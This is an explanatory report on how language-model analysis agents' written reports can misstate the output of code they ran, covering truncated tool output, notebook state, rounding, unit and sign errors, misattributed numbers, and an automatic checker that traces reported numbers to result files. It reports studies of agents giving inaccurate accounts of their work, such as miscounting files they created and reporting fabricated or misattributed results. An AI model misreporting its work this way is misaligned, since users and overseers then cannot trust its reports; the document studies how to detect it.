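# When a language model's written report does not match the output of the code it ran

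## How executed code becomes a written report

An analysis agent is a language model that writes and runs code on data over several steps and then reports what it found. A user uploads a spreadsheet, asks a question in ordinary language and gets back a few paragraphs with numbers and sometimes charts. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 such systems and found that most concentrate on exploring data, plotting it and fitting statistical models.

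An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, executes the code and does the arithmetic. The language model then writes the report, generating each number the same way it generates any other word. As a result, the report is not guaranteed to match the executed output, which is whatever the code produced when it ran: printed text, tables, files, plots and error messages. The report can misstate the results of a correct analysis, and a reader who has only the written report cannot tell.

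### The agent loop

Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, write the loop out formally. The agent starts with a question $q$, data files $\mathcal{F}$ and some notes $d$ about the task. At step $t$ the model emits a thought $\tau_t$, a short text about what to do next, and an action $\alpha_t$, which is a piece of code. The interpreter runs the code and returns an observation $z_t$, usually the text that the code printed. All of this accumulates in a history:

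$$h_t = (q, \mathcal{F}, d, \tau_0, \alpha_0, z_0, \ldots, \tau_{t-1}, \alpha_{t-1}, z_{t-1})$$

The model draws its next thought and action from a probability distribution that depends on $h_t$. The loop ends when the model gives its answer or reaches a step limit.

The model writes the report the same way, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the text in the model's context, which is the history plus the report so far. The interpreter's variables are not in the context, so if the code computed a value without printing it, the model can get that value only by running more code. A printed value is in the context as a string of characters, perhaps among thousands of other numbers, and the model has to reproduce or convert those characters rather than look the value up. Jin and colleagues make the related point that a linear history of this sort loses the link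 between a number in the answer and the computation that produced it.

A 2025 version of *Code execution tool*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature that lets the company's Claude models run code, includes a short example of the full cycle. The user asks for the mean and standard deviation of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Claude writes a few lines of Python, and the interpreter prints 5.5 and 2.8722813232690143. Claude then writes that the standard deviation is "approximately 2.87". It rounded the number correctly, but did so while writing the reply, not by running code.

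In practice the observation is often shorter than the output. The harness, the program that connects the model to its tools, decides what the model gets. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) gives one common rule as a formula, where $y$ is the complete output and $B$ is a length limit:

$$\mathrm{view}(y) = \begin{cases} y, & |y| \le B \\ \mathrm{head}(y) \,\|\, n \,\|\, \mathrm{tail}(y), & |y| > B \end{cases}$$

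Some harnesses give the model only the beginning and end of a long output, with a notice stating its full size and the path of a file holding the rest. Others discard the rest. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) examines the code of seven agent frameworks and reports that one, langchain-core, keeps only the first 500 characters of a tool's output, while another, smolagents, deletes the middle of any output over 20,000 characters. Harnesses can also remove output because it is old. In one mode, the agent in *ToolSelf* (2026) keeps only the ten most recent tool responses complete and replaces each older one with a placeholder that gives the number of omitted lines. A table from early in the analysis may therefore be gone from the context when the model writes about it.

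How often tool output is shortened depends heavily on the tools. Sehgal and colleagues found that 3,827 of 11,189 results (34%) were shortened in an agent that diagnosed faults from operating-system traces, and the tools that list things overflowed most. *TurnCost* (2026) found truncation markers in only 0.92% of 56,164 observations by coding agents, whose tools return short output by design, but 367 of the 600 runs contained at least one. An analysis agent that prints whole tables is probably closer to the fault-diagnosing agent, but neither study measured one.

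*Inference after coding agents* (2026), which logged what agents did at each stage of a data analysis, found that they began the report partway through the analysis and updated it as they went. About 23.5% of them edited the script containing their final analysis after they had started writing it up. Any sentence written before such an edit describes the older script's results unless the agent revises it. Some systems also split the work among several models, one of which writes the report, as Rahman and colleagues describe. That model may receive only what the other models pass on and never the raw output.

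### Notebooks, kernels and result files

Many agents, like many human analysts, work in a notebook, a document that combines code, its output and explanatory text. Each block of code or text is called a cell. The best-known notebook software comes from the open-source project Jupyter. It saves the notebook as a file and runs the code in a separate process, called the kernel, which returns the output. Jupyter's *Architecture* explains that the kernel receives only the cells it is sent to execute, not the notebook document.

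The kernel's state is the set of variables it holds in memory, which persists from one cell to the next. *FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) describes this state as a shared store through which cells communicate, in whatever order someone runs them. The state therefore depends on that order, which may differ from the order on the page. It also depends on how many times each cell runs. If a cell converts a churn rate of 0.0804 to a percentage by multiplying it by 100 and overwriting the original variable, running the cell once gives 8.04, but running it twice gives 804. The code looks the same in both cases.

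A notebook saved to disk keeps a limited record of what ran. Jupyter's *The Notebook file format* specifies that a code cell stores its source, its outputs and an execution count, which shows when the cell last ran relative to the others. Timestamps are optional. If the cell failed, the output can include the error's name, its message and the traceback (the list of calls that led to the error).

A result file is anything the code writes to disk, such as a table of estimates or an image of a plot. Its contents enter the model's context only when the model opens the file. Without a directory listing, the context may not even show that the file exists. Claude, for example, does not receive the list of files that its code execution tool captures, so Anthropic advises developers to prompt it to list the output directory in the same command that saves the file.

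### Faithful and correct

The following example is constructed. A company tries a loyalty offer on roughly half of its customers and asks an analysis agent how the two groups compare. The agent's code prints this table:

```
group          n   mean_spend    churn
control     5012        412.4   0.0804
treatment   4987        398.7   0.0713
```

Spend is in dollars per customer, and churn is the share of customers who cancelled. The agent reports:

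> Customers in the treatment group spent less on average than those in the control group ($398.70 against $412.40), and a smaller share of them cancelled (7.13% against 8.04%).

A claim is one checkable statement in a report. Every claim here is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the executed output it describes. A faithful claim can still be incorrect, because a correct claim must be true of the data and answer the question asked. Suppose the code skipped every customer whose cancellation field was blank, but a blank in this company's database means that the customer stayed. Both churn rates would then be too high. The report repeats those rates exactly, so it would be faithful but incorrect.

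If the code was correct but the agent wrote that treatment customers spent 412.40 dollars and control customers 398.70, the table is right and the sentence reverses the finding. A claim can also be correct by luck, when the code is flawed and the agent misquotes its output, but the misquoted figure happens to be the true one.

Anthropic's small example has the same ambiguity. The Python function Claude used divides by the number of values, which gives 2.87. If the ten numbers were a sample from a larger population, a statistician would normally divide by nine and get 3.03. "Approximately 2.87" matches the code's output in both cases, but whether it is correct depends on what the user wanted.

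Catching the swapped spending figures requires comparing the sentence that reports them with the script's output. The usual checks look at the code, but the script contains no mistake, and rerunning it prints the same correct table. Grading the final answer does not help much either. If the test question was which group had the lower churn, the agent's answer of "treatment" matches the key, and the sentence about spending goes unread.

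*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from a software project that had six files describing pending tasks. An agent created four more, then reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14, although the directory listing showed ten. The agent had created and saved the files correctly, so a test of the work itself would have passed. Yang and colleagues argue that evaluators should score the task and the report separately, because an agent can give an accurate report of unfinished work or an inaccurate report of finished work.

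### Kinds of mismatch

How a checker can find an unfaithful claim depends on where the error was introduced. For a number, the checker first establishes whether it is traceable, meaning that the record of the run contains it as the value of the same quantity the report describes. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, distinguishes numbers that belong to another result from numbers with no source. The example sentences below are invented, and several also invent a little more of the same analysis.

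| Kind of mismatch | Sentence in the report | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rounding, sign or unit | "Treatment churn was 0.07%." | 0.0713, which is 7.13% |
| Misattributed number | "Treatment customers spent 412.40 dollars on average." | 412.4, as the control group's mean |
| Number not found | "The difference in churn is significant (p = 0.03)." | No significance test |
| Data referencing error (a misread table) | "The treatment group did better on both measures." | Lower mean spend in the treatment group |
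| Unsignalled failure | "No customer appears in both groups." | A check that reported success after loading an empty file |
| Stale output | "Without the test accounts, treatment churn was 7.13%." | 0.0713, from a run before the code removed those accounts |
| Plot that does not show the claim | "The gap in churn widened every month." | Two plotted lines that cross in the third month |

The kinds overlap. The sentence that gives treatment customers a mean of 412.40 dollars contains a misattributed number, and the model may well have made this error by misreading a row. A number that doesn't appear in the output may also have been calculated from it rather than invented. If the agent had written that churn was 0.91 percentage points lower in the treatment group, a search of the output for 0.91 would find nothing, but subtracting the churn rates in the table gives that figure.

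### What the record must contain

All of these checks compare a claim with the record: the code, its outputs, their order and the result files. If part of the record is missing, some mismatches will be undetectable by any method.

Each output needs to be stored in two versions, the complete one and the one the model received. Sehgal and colleagues point out that an ordinary run log stores what the harness delivered to the model, so it doesn't show anything lost before that point. The complete output alone can make a sentence in the report look well grounded when the model never received the row that supports it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* could measure the losses only because its transcripts held both versions. *Harness or Model?* (2026) tested a cap of 30,000 bytes on tool output but archived only a 2,000-character preview of each result, so nobody could establish afterwards whether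 the cap had ever taken effect.

A saved notebook does not preserve the order of events well enough. Rerunning a cell overwrites its previous output, which scientists complained about in *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025). Gaps in the execution counts show that someone reran or removed cells, as *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) notes, but they don't show what those cells printed. An append-only log that stores each piece of code with its output avoids this problem. It should also keep failed runs, with their error messages and return codes, because a report may be based on one of them.

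The instructions to agents in *DataPraxis* (2026), a system that builds data-analysis tasks, are a reasonable model for handling scripts and result files. Under them, each step must leave a self-contained script that reproduces the key numbers from saved inputs, a log of assumptions and intermediate values, and a file of results. The agent may not correct the result file by hand while leaving code that contradicts it. The agent writes the log itself, so the log needs the same checking as the report.

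An agent's own report is a poor substitute for the execution record. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked language models 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks. The models answered 52.0% correctly from the agents' reports, 73.6% from only the text visible in the terminal, and 92.7% from the full execution record. The comparison somewhat favours the record because Xu and colleagues excluded questions that it could not at least partly answer, but this changed the gap between the reports and the full record by only about half a percentage point.

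Even a fairly full record sometimes doesn't show what state the work was in when an agent made a claim about it. Yang and colleagues started with 395 claims that agents had admitted or corrected after users challenged them, and left 56 unclassified for this reason.

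## Comparing a reported value with a computed one: rounding, units, signs and comparisons

Given a complete record, a checker can compare each number in a report with the value that the code produced. The two often look different even when the report is faithful. For example, the code prints 0.0713 and the agent writes "7.1%", or the code prints -13.7 and the agent writes "13.70 dollars less". The checker therefore has to work out what the sentence claims, then decide how much difference to allow. The examples below assume that the checker has already found the right source for each number, which is a separate problem.

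### Splitting a report into claims

A sentence can contain several claims, and only some of them may be faithful. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, split the findings of 20 published cancer papers into 2,190 claims, which an agent then tried to reproduce. One finding was that women with a certain type of breast cancer had a mean age at diagnosis of 63, a median of 62 and a range of 33 to 97. They split this into three claims, each repeating the description of the patients so that a checker could judge it alone.

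The sentence about the loyalty offer makes six claims. Four are values and two are comparisons, one of spending and one of churn. The comparisons need their own entries because a sentence could give all four values correctly and still wrongly say that treatment customers spent more. For each claim, the checker records the quantity, the group, the number exactly as written, its unit and any word that gives a direction.

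Mistakes in the comparison look like mistakes by the agent. Zhu, White and colleagues (2026), in *NumTrace*, audited agents that answer questions from company filings. The audit used a pattern-matching program to extract the numbers. In an early sample, 172 of 224 apparent failures were caused by the scoring program, which sometimes misread how the agent had written a period, for example, or counted a refusal as a missing answer. Repairs cut this to 2 of 78 in a new sample. Even so, a financial analyst later reviewed 31 claims that had failed the check of digits and arithmetic and found 26 of them correct. A person should review the failures before counting them as errors.

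### The rounding rule

A reported number agrees with a computed one if, in the same unit, they differ by at most half a unit in the last reported decimal place:

$$|r - s\,x| \le \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10^{-d}$$

Here $r$ is the reported number, $d$ is how many decimal places it has, $x$ is the computed value, and $s$ is the factor that converts $x$ to the unit used in the report. For a proportion reported as a percentage, $s$ is 100. Treatment churn of 0.0713 is 7.13%, so "7.1%" agrees because it is off by 0.03 and the rule allows 0.05. "7.2%" does not agree because it is off by 0.07. "0.07%", which an agent could produce by rounding 0.0713 and adding a percent sign, does not agree either.

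*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an AI research agent that reported errors of approximately 0.00253, 0.0362 and 0.00378, all below a reference error of 0.1527. The recorded errors were 0.002534, 0.036155 and 0.003782, and the recorded reference error was 0.152725. All four reported values satisfy the rule, and the three recorded errors are below the reference.

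Values qualified by words such as "about" need a larger tolerance. Zhu and colleagues double the allowance for them, while *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025), a protocol for verifying numbers in model-written answers, lets the developer set a separate tolerance. Whole numbers that end in zeros still require judgement about which digits are exact. If an agent writes "about $400" for 398.70, a checker that treats the last zero as exact will allow a difference of only $1, even after doubling, and will reject the sentence, although few readers would object to it.

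Rounding twice can produce a wrong digit. If the code computes 2.449 and prints 2.45, the agent may round again and write 2.5, although 2.449 rounds to 2.4. The rule catches this error only if the checker has the unrounded value, which differs from 2.5 by 0.051, more than the limit of 0.05. Against the printed 2.45, both 2.4 and 2.5 are off by exactly 0.05. A checker that uses ordinary floating-point numbers would accept 2.5 and reject 2.4, because the computer stores 2.45 as a slightly larger number. Decimal arithmetic avoids that problem but cannot recover the digit that the code dropped.

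### Percentage tolerances and the finance agent

Many graders instead allow a fixed percentage difference. Liu and colleagues count a number as reproduced if it is within 5% of the published one. That tolerance is reasonable for checking whether a new analysis gives a similar answer to an old one, but far too loose for checking whether a report copied a number correctly. The two mean spends in the loyalty table are less than 5% apart, so an agent that reported the control group's mean as the treatment group's would pass.

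A tight percentage tolerance can reject small numbers that are correctly rounded. In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran one financial research agent repeatedly on the same questions. In one failed run, the agent rounded 60.41 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) to 60. The unit and the rounding were both correct, since 60 is off by 0.41 and the half-unit rule allows 0.5. But the grader, a language model, allowed only a 0.5% difference, and 60 is 0.68% below 60.41. The paper does not give the value in the answer key. If it was 60.41, the agent failed for giving too few digits. That matters if the user needs those digits, but it does not make the sentence unfaithful. The same 0.5% tolerance would let an agent report the treatment group's mean spend as $400.60 instead of $398.70.

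Galeone and colleagues found a more serious error in another run of the same question, where the agent divided by one business segment's revenue instead of the whole company's. If the agent repeated the result accurately, its report was faithful to the output but incorrect, and comparing the two would not reveal the error.

### Differences between two values

For the loyalty offer, the differences between the groups are as follows.

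| | Control | Treatment | Treatment minus control | Relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean spend | $412.40 | $398.70 | -$13.70 | -3.3% |
| Churn | 8.04% | 7.13% | -0.91 percentage points | -11.3% |

"Mean spend rose by 13.70 dollars" has the right size but the wrong sign. The checker should compare the size using the rounding rule and check the direction word separately, because "fell by 13.70 dollars" is faithful without a minus sign. The order of subtraction in the code also matters. In an example from *FinChain* (2025), a test of financial reasoning, GPT-5-mini subtracted the old value from the new one and got about -0.123, but the answer key subtracted the new from the old. If the loyalty script had subtracted treatment from control, it would have printed a positive 13.7 for lower spending.

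Percent and percentage points are easy to confuse in the churn row. Percentage points measure the gap between two percentages, so churn was 0.91 points lower. "Churn was 0.91% lower" would mean that it fell from 8.04% to about 7.97%, which understates the relative drop about twelvefold. A sample answer in Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026), the benchmark that supplied the questions for the finance agent above, contains this slip. The model first describes an insurer's medical costs, at 86.2% of premium revenue, as "1.2 percentage points above" an 85% threshold, and later as "1.2% above" it. It also calls 91.9% "6.9% above" the threshold, when the relative difference is 8.1%. The checks that Vals AI lists as missed concern something else, so the slip apparently didn't lower the model's score. Readers can work out the meaning because the answer gives both levels, but "6.9% above" would be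 misleading on its own.

A relative change also needs the right base, the number to divide by. For churn "lower than in the control group", the base is the control rate, which gives 11.3%. Dividing the difference by the treatment rate gives 12.8%, which is wrong here even though every input came from the table. Reversing a comparison changes the base, so when treatment customers spent 3.3% less than control customers, control customers spent 3.4% more than treatment customers.

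If the agent reverses the groups and writes that control customers spent 3.3% less, searching for the number won't catch the error. Replacing the group names with their values exposes it, because the sentence then says 412.40 is less than 398.70.

Subtracting one rounded number from another can double the rounding error. *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which tests claims in research papers, gives the example of a 21.8-point gain, calculated as 79.1 minus 57.3. Rounding could have moved each score by up to 0.05, so the difference could be off by 0.1, twice what the rounding rule allows. The paper left seven claims undecided for this reason. In the loyalty table, the true churn difference could be anywhere from 0.90 to 0.92 points, and the relative drop from 11.2% to 11.4%. An agent that correctly reported 0.90 points from the unrounded variables would seem to contradict the table. The checker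 should rerun the subtraction on the unrounded values or, if they are gone, leave the claim undecided.

### Units and magnitudes

The column heading `mean_spend` gives no unit. An agent that writes "$412.40" either took the dollar sign from the notes about the data or guessed it. If the notes give the unit as euros or thousands of dollars, the sentence is wrong even though its digits match. If nothing in the record gives a unit, the checker should mark the unit as unsupported and ask for the data's documentation. Automatic checks often omit this step. For example, the system in *Vibe-Trading* (2026) checks reported numbers against tool results but does not guarantee every unit label.

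Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 had read a column printed in dollars as thousands of dollars and turned $542 into "$0.54 million". Some of their other questions use Form 13F, on which US investment managers list their holdings. Filings before January 3, 2023 give values in thousands of dollars, and later ones give them in dollars. If an agent compares quarters across that date without converting, holdings will appear to grow a thousandfold.

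The factor $s$ in the rounding rule must therefore come from the stated units. A checker that tries several factors until one fits will accept "$0.54 million" when the computed value is $542. Zhu and colleagues' value check ignores factors of 1,000, but a separate check catches wrong units. The grading instructions in *FinRetrieval* (2026) treat "13.359 million" and "13,359 thousand" as equal, and a thousandfold difference as an error.

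Converting a value while writing can introduce an error. *Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (2026) describes smaller models that found the right intermediate values but then misplaced the decimal point, giving -1936.82 instead of -19368.16.

Some unit conversions require raising a value to a power instead of multiplying it. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, which tested an agent on clinical data, several runs reported a hazard ratio (a ratio of the rates at which an event occurs) of 1.075 for each additional letter a patient could read on an eye chart. The agent had copied the number correctly, but clinicians usually state this ratio per five letters, which gives $1.075^5$, or about 1.44. An agent that reported 1.075 as the ratio per five letters would understate the effect, and a checker that multiplied 1.075 by five would reject the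 correct figure.

### Rounding that changes a conclusion

Some violations of the rounding rule are harmless. In *VADE* (2026), a set of graded tasks built from professional documents, Grok 4.6 divided 22,563 by 26,044 and wrote 86.64%, although the result, 86.634%, rounds to 86.63%. The answer failed under the strict grading. Answers that failed only because of rounding, decimal places, page references or formatting made up 2.8% of all failures.

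A correctly rounded number can still mislead. Suppose the loyalty analysis had included a significance test with p = 0.0504, and the company accepts results at 0.05 or below. "p = 0.05" is correctly rounded, but it makes the result appear to meet a threshold it missed. Rounding can also hide a difference. Both groups' average spending rounds to 400 dollars at the nearest hundred, so an agent working from the rounded figures might write that the offer had no effect on spending.

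A checker should test the conclusion separately, using the unrounded values. To test "significant at the 5% level", for example, it compares the computed p-value, 0.0504, with 0.05 and ignores the rounded number in the report. It can then grade the error by its effect, as *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) does for models that diagnose faults in cloud software. On that paper's scale, a single small mismatch with negligible impact scores 1, and numeric errors that affect three or more hypotheses score 5.

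### How common these errors are

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 count sign, unit or direction errors separately, and even fewer do so for reports on executed code. *Fin-RATE* (2026), for example, puts rounding errors, which are often harmless, in the same category as percentage-point errors, which often are not.

The audit by Zhu and colleagues is fairly close to this case, because software evaluated the formulas and the model then wrote the report. Among 350 claims about a change that passed the check of digits and arithmetic, 20 (5.7%) gave a direction that contradicted the reference answer. All 20 also failed the separate check of what the number referred to, which suggests the agents had used the wrong inputs or formula rather than writing "rose" for "fell" when reporting a correct result.

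Other figures come from models solving problems rather than reporting results. In *FinChain*, sign or direction errors affected between 0% and 2% of 200 sampled questions, depending on the model. Small models working without a calculator can do much worse. *FinVeriQA* (2026) found that whenever Ministral 3 8B got an absolute change wrong, it had dropped the minus sign, for instance giving 11.30 instead of -11.30.

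*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, a clinical study, compared an analysis agent's summaries with its execution logs, and most matched. In one run, however, the agent reported a hazard ratio in the wrong direction and confidently explained that better initial eyesight went with a shorter-lasting benefit. The study attributes this to an implementation error, which only an expert reading the code could have detected.

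## Tracing each number to the result it describes

Checking a reported number's rounding, sign and unit requires comparing it with the right computed value. Searching the record for the number itself is the simplest way to find that value, but it would not catch the misattributed mean of $412.40 for treatment customers, because the output contains 412.4 for the control group.

An invented number can also match a value in a long output by chance. Suppose the agent had saved churn rates for 1,000 customer segments, spread evenly between 5% and 10%. That range contains only about 500 values with two decimal places, so an invented rate within it would have roughly an 86% chance of matching at least one segment.

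In a test reported in *Beyond fabrication*, researchers took 1,351 numbers from papers written by AI agents and raised each by seven units in its last decimal place, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. They then searched the agents' result files for the altered values and found matches for about 88% of them.

When a number in a report matches one in a source, how much the match proves depends on where the report's number came from. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared official disaster reports with reports that language models wrote from social media posts. A program searched each day's posts for the numbers in both kinds of report, and Kumar checked 25 matches from each kind by hand. In 24 of the 25 matches from model-written reports, the report and the post referred to the same quantity. The same was true of only 4 of the 25 from official reports, whose figures mostly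 came from other sources. An analysis agent usually takes its numbers from its own files, but those files can hold thousands of results, and a match doesn't show which one the agent used.

### Labelling 256 numbers by hand

The papers examined in *Beyond fabrication* come from a benchmark that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Into the Unknown*. Nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, and 114 of the 135 submissions failed an integrity check by a language model. The public release includes the agents' working files. *Beyond fabrication* uses these files to trace 256 numbers sampled from 18 submissions, and assigns each number one of four labels.

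| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity described, allowing for rounding | 158 |
| Wrong source (misattributed) | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run, dataset or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the available files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, such as a tolerance, or the program extracted it by mistake | 45 |

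Leaving out the last group, 53 of 211 numbers were unsupported, and 47 of those 53 (89%) were misattributed. However, the researchers had oversampled numbers that an automatic checker had approved, because they also wanted to measure the checker's accuracy. They corrected for this by weighting. For example, if they had sampled 10 of the 50 unapproved numbers in a paper, each would count five times. After weighting, 81% of the unsupported numbers were misattributed.

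The team fixed the checker's thresholds for approving a number before any labelling began. One annotator then labelled 184 numbers in a development sample while the team settled its labelling rules. To confirm the results, the team drew another 72 numbers from eight new submissions. For each number, the annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the result files, and could open other files, but could not see the checker's verdict.

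A second annotator labelled 48 of the 72 confirmation numbers without seeing the first annotator's labels. They agreed on 45. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.89. Kappa had been 0.75 before the first annotator changed four labels that broke the written rules. In all four cases, the new label matched the one the second annotator had chosen. Both annotators belonged to the research team.

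The first annotator was less consistent when relabelling 20 development numbers blind, and gave only 15 the same label as before. All five changes were towards "wrong source", so the development sample may contain more misattributed numbers than the table shows.

### How numbers end up in the wrong place

The misattributed numbers fell into several patterns.

| Pattern | What the paper reported | What the files contained |
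|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | 0.0453, the standard deviation of the error in a different run |
| Wrong method | A fidelity (closeness to the intended quantum state) of 0.9992 for the proposed method | 0.99920, the fidelity of the baseline, the method used for comparison |
| Wrong aggregation | A mean relative error over three seeds | One seed's value, or the absolute error |
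| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control that used raw inputs | 0.1437, the error of a version that used a learned encoder |
| Setting instead of result | A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A value in the training configuration |
| Unrelated line | A quantum circuit that needed 1.57 times as many operations of one type | A timer line recording 1.57 seconds |

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. Researchers repeat an experiment with several seeds to see how much the result varies by chance, and a paper that reports one seed's score as the average hides that variation. Reporting the baseline's score as the proposed method's is worse, because the comparison between the two is often the paper's main result. The rounding rule does not catch these errors, because 0.0453 rounds to 0.045 regardless of which seed or method produced it.

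The match with the timer line is probably a coincidence, because an agent is unlikely to have copied a duration into a sentence about circuit size. The number's real origin is unknown. An invented number that happened to match something could also be labeled "wrong source", which makes the 81% figure harder to interpret. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 50 matched an entry somewhere in the files, but so did about 88% of the deliberately altered values. The match rate alone therefore cannot show that the agents took these numbers from their files.

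The resemblance between the sentence and the entry is better evidence of a number's source. If the fidelity reported for one method matches a baseline's fidelity to four decimal places, the baseline's entry is a very plausible source. The study attributes only a few cases to unrelated lines, but it does not count how many of the 47 numbers fit each pattern.

Some evaluations do not separate misattributed numbers from invented ones. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) uses the label "result fabrication" whenever a reported result differs from what the code produced. In about 86% of its 206 cases, the number conflicted with a stored log or file. In one, a paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the results file recorded 2.2 and no file supported the larger figure. A baseline's score reported for the wrong method would get the same label, although an agent that copies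 from the wrong row needs a different fix from one that makes up results.

Business reports contain similar errors. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026), an investment practitioner read memos that language models had written from company filings. Some memos swapped adjacent rows in a table of company forecasts. Others treated operating cash flow as free cash flow without subtracting capital spending.

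### How the automatic checker works

The checker in *Beyond fabrication* compares both a number's value and the words around it. It uses no language model, so the same files always produce the same verdicts.

The checker starts by extracting every number in the paper that has a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It keeps the surrounding 160 characters for a number in running text, and the row label, column heading and caption for a number in a table. It skips whole numbers, because most of those in scientific papers are counts, indices or years. In a business report, this would leave out figures such as the 5,012 customers in the control group.

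Only files written by code, such as results tables and logs, count as evidence. The agent's notes, scripts and paper don't count, because a number typed there may not have come from an experiment. An early version of the checker accidentally indexed the text of the finished paper, so a number in the paper could count as evidence for itself. The researchers noticed this while labelling the development sample and fixed it.

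The checker stores each number in the evidence files with the words that identify it. In a table, these are the column heading and the first fields of the row. In a JSON file, they are the names the value is stored under. In a log, they are the whole line. The checker also stores the words in the file's path. It ignores bulk data, such as tables with more than 200 rows, because a summary figure rarely comes from one row of raw data.

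Next, the checker finds every entry that matches the reported number under the rounding rule. If the paper gives a percentage, it also tries the stored value multiplied by 100. It then scores how well each matching entry fits the text:

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of meaningful words around the reported number, $E$ is the set stored with the entry, $|C \cap E|$ is the number of words they share, and $|C \cup E|$ is the number of different words in the two sets combined. The score is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they share no words. Dividing by $|C \cup E|$ lowers the scores of long, general entries that share a few words with almost any sentence. The checker keeps the highest score, which must be at least 0.12.

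For example, suppose the loyalty results are in a file called `summary.csv`, and the report gives "mean spend in the control group" as $412.40. The words from the report are "mean", "spend", "control" and "group", and the words stored with the entry are "mean", "spend", "control" and "summary". The two lists share three of their five distinct words, so the score is $3/(\sqrt{5}\sqrt{4})$, or 0.67.

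A high score can still be luck if a file contains many similar numbers under similar names. The checker therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, which are false values close to the reported one. They lie 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place above and below it. For 0.4583, they run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker then calculates:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of decoys that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of decoys}}$$

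With ten decoys, $p$ is 1/11 (0.09) if the reported number beats them all and 2/11 (0.18) if one decoy equals or beats it. The limit is 0.1, so the number fails if there is even one such decoy.

Each number gets one of three verdicts. It is "certified" if it passes both tests, "unattributed" if its value matches an entry but it fails at least one test, and "untraced" if its value matches nothing outside the bulk data.

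### Two numbers from the study, and one it would get wrong

One paper stated that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better match was 0.87487, stored as `half_chain_entropy_bits`. It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. A human labeled the number "traceable".

Another paper gave 0.1000 as an encoder's result. The value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a training setting that scored 0.11, just below the limit, so the verdict was "unattributed". The human label was "wrong source". A plain search for the value would have accepted both numbers.

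The loyalty table shows how a misattributed number can still pass. Suppose the report gives "mean spend in the treatment group" as $412.40. The only matching entry is the control group's mean, but its label shares two of the description's six different words, "mean" and "spend", for a score of $2/(\sqrt{6}\sqrt{4})$, or 0.41. None of the decoys, which run from 412.30 to 412.50, matches anything in such a small file, so the checker certifies the number.

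The correct sentence about the control group scored higher, at 0.67, but the checker does not compare the two scores. It scores only entries whose values match, so it never looks up the treatment group's mean, which is 398.7.

### How accurate the checker is

Precision is the share of certified numbers that are traceable, and recall is the share of traceable numbers that the checker certifies. In the confirmation sample, 27 of the 29 certified numbers were traceable. After weighting, precision was 95% and recall was 34%. Coverage, the share of all reported results that the checker certified, was 23%. Across both samples, 78 of 85 certified numbers were traceable (92%, 95% confidence interval 84% to 97%).

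Searching for the value alone matched every traceable number, but also 87% of the unsupported ones in the confirmation sample and 95% in the development sample. A failed search is more useful, but only 3 of the 211 reported results matched nothing, and none of the three was traceable.

Comparing words produced most of the improvement. Across all 211 numbers, requiring a minimum score raised precision from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoy test lowered recall without raising precision further, but it cut the share of deliberately altered values that the checker certified from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoy test is therefore mainly useful for catching invented numbers that happen to match something.

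The researchers also tried replacing exact words with sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They tuned this version to the same precision as the original checker on part of the development sample. It accepted 21 of the 129 numbers not used for tuning, while the original checker accepted 57. Exact words matter in names such as `rel_l2_std`, where only "std" distinguishes a standard deviation from a mean.

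### Comparing the checker with a language model

The researchers also gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5. For each number, the model could see only the labelling guide, the surrounding text and the three entries the annotators had seen. The table compares the methods on the same 129 numbers, of which 94 were traceable and 35 were not.

| Method | Accepted | Precision | Traceable numbers found | Unsupported numbers accepted |
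|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 74% | 94 of 94 | 33 of 35 |
| Checker | 57 | 89% | 51 of 94 | 6 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 89% | 91 of 94 | 11 of 35 |
| Checker and Claude both accept | 52 | 98% | 51 of 94 | 1 of 35 |

The checker and the model have the same precision here, but the model accepts nearly twice as many unsupported numbers. Its precision stays high because it also accepts almost all the traceable numbers. The gap is larger over all 211 numbers, where the model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, and the checker accepted 7.

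The two methods work well together, since a number that both accept is very likely to be traceable. When only the model accepted a number, the number was traceable in 40 of 50 cases, so a person should still check these. The model relied on the checker's search for the three entries, and the study did not test how well the model would find them itself.

### Why an uncertified number may still be right

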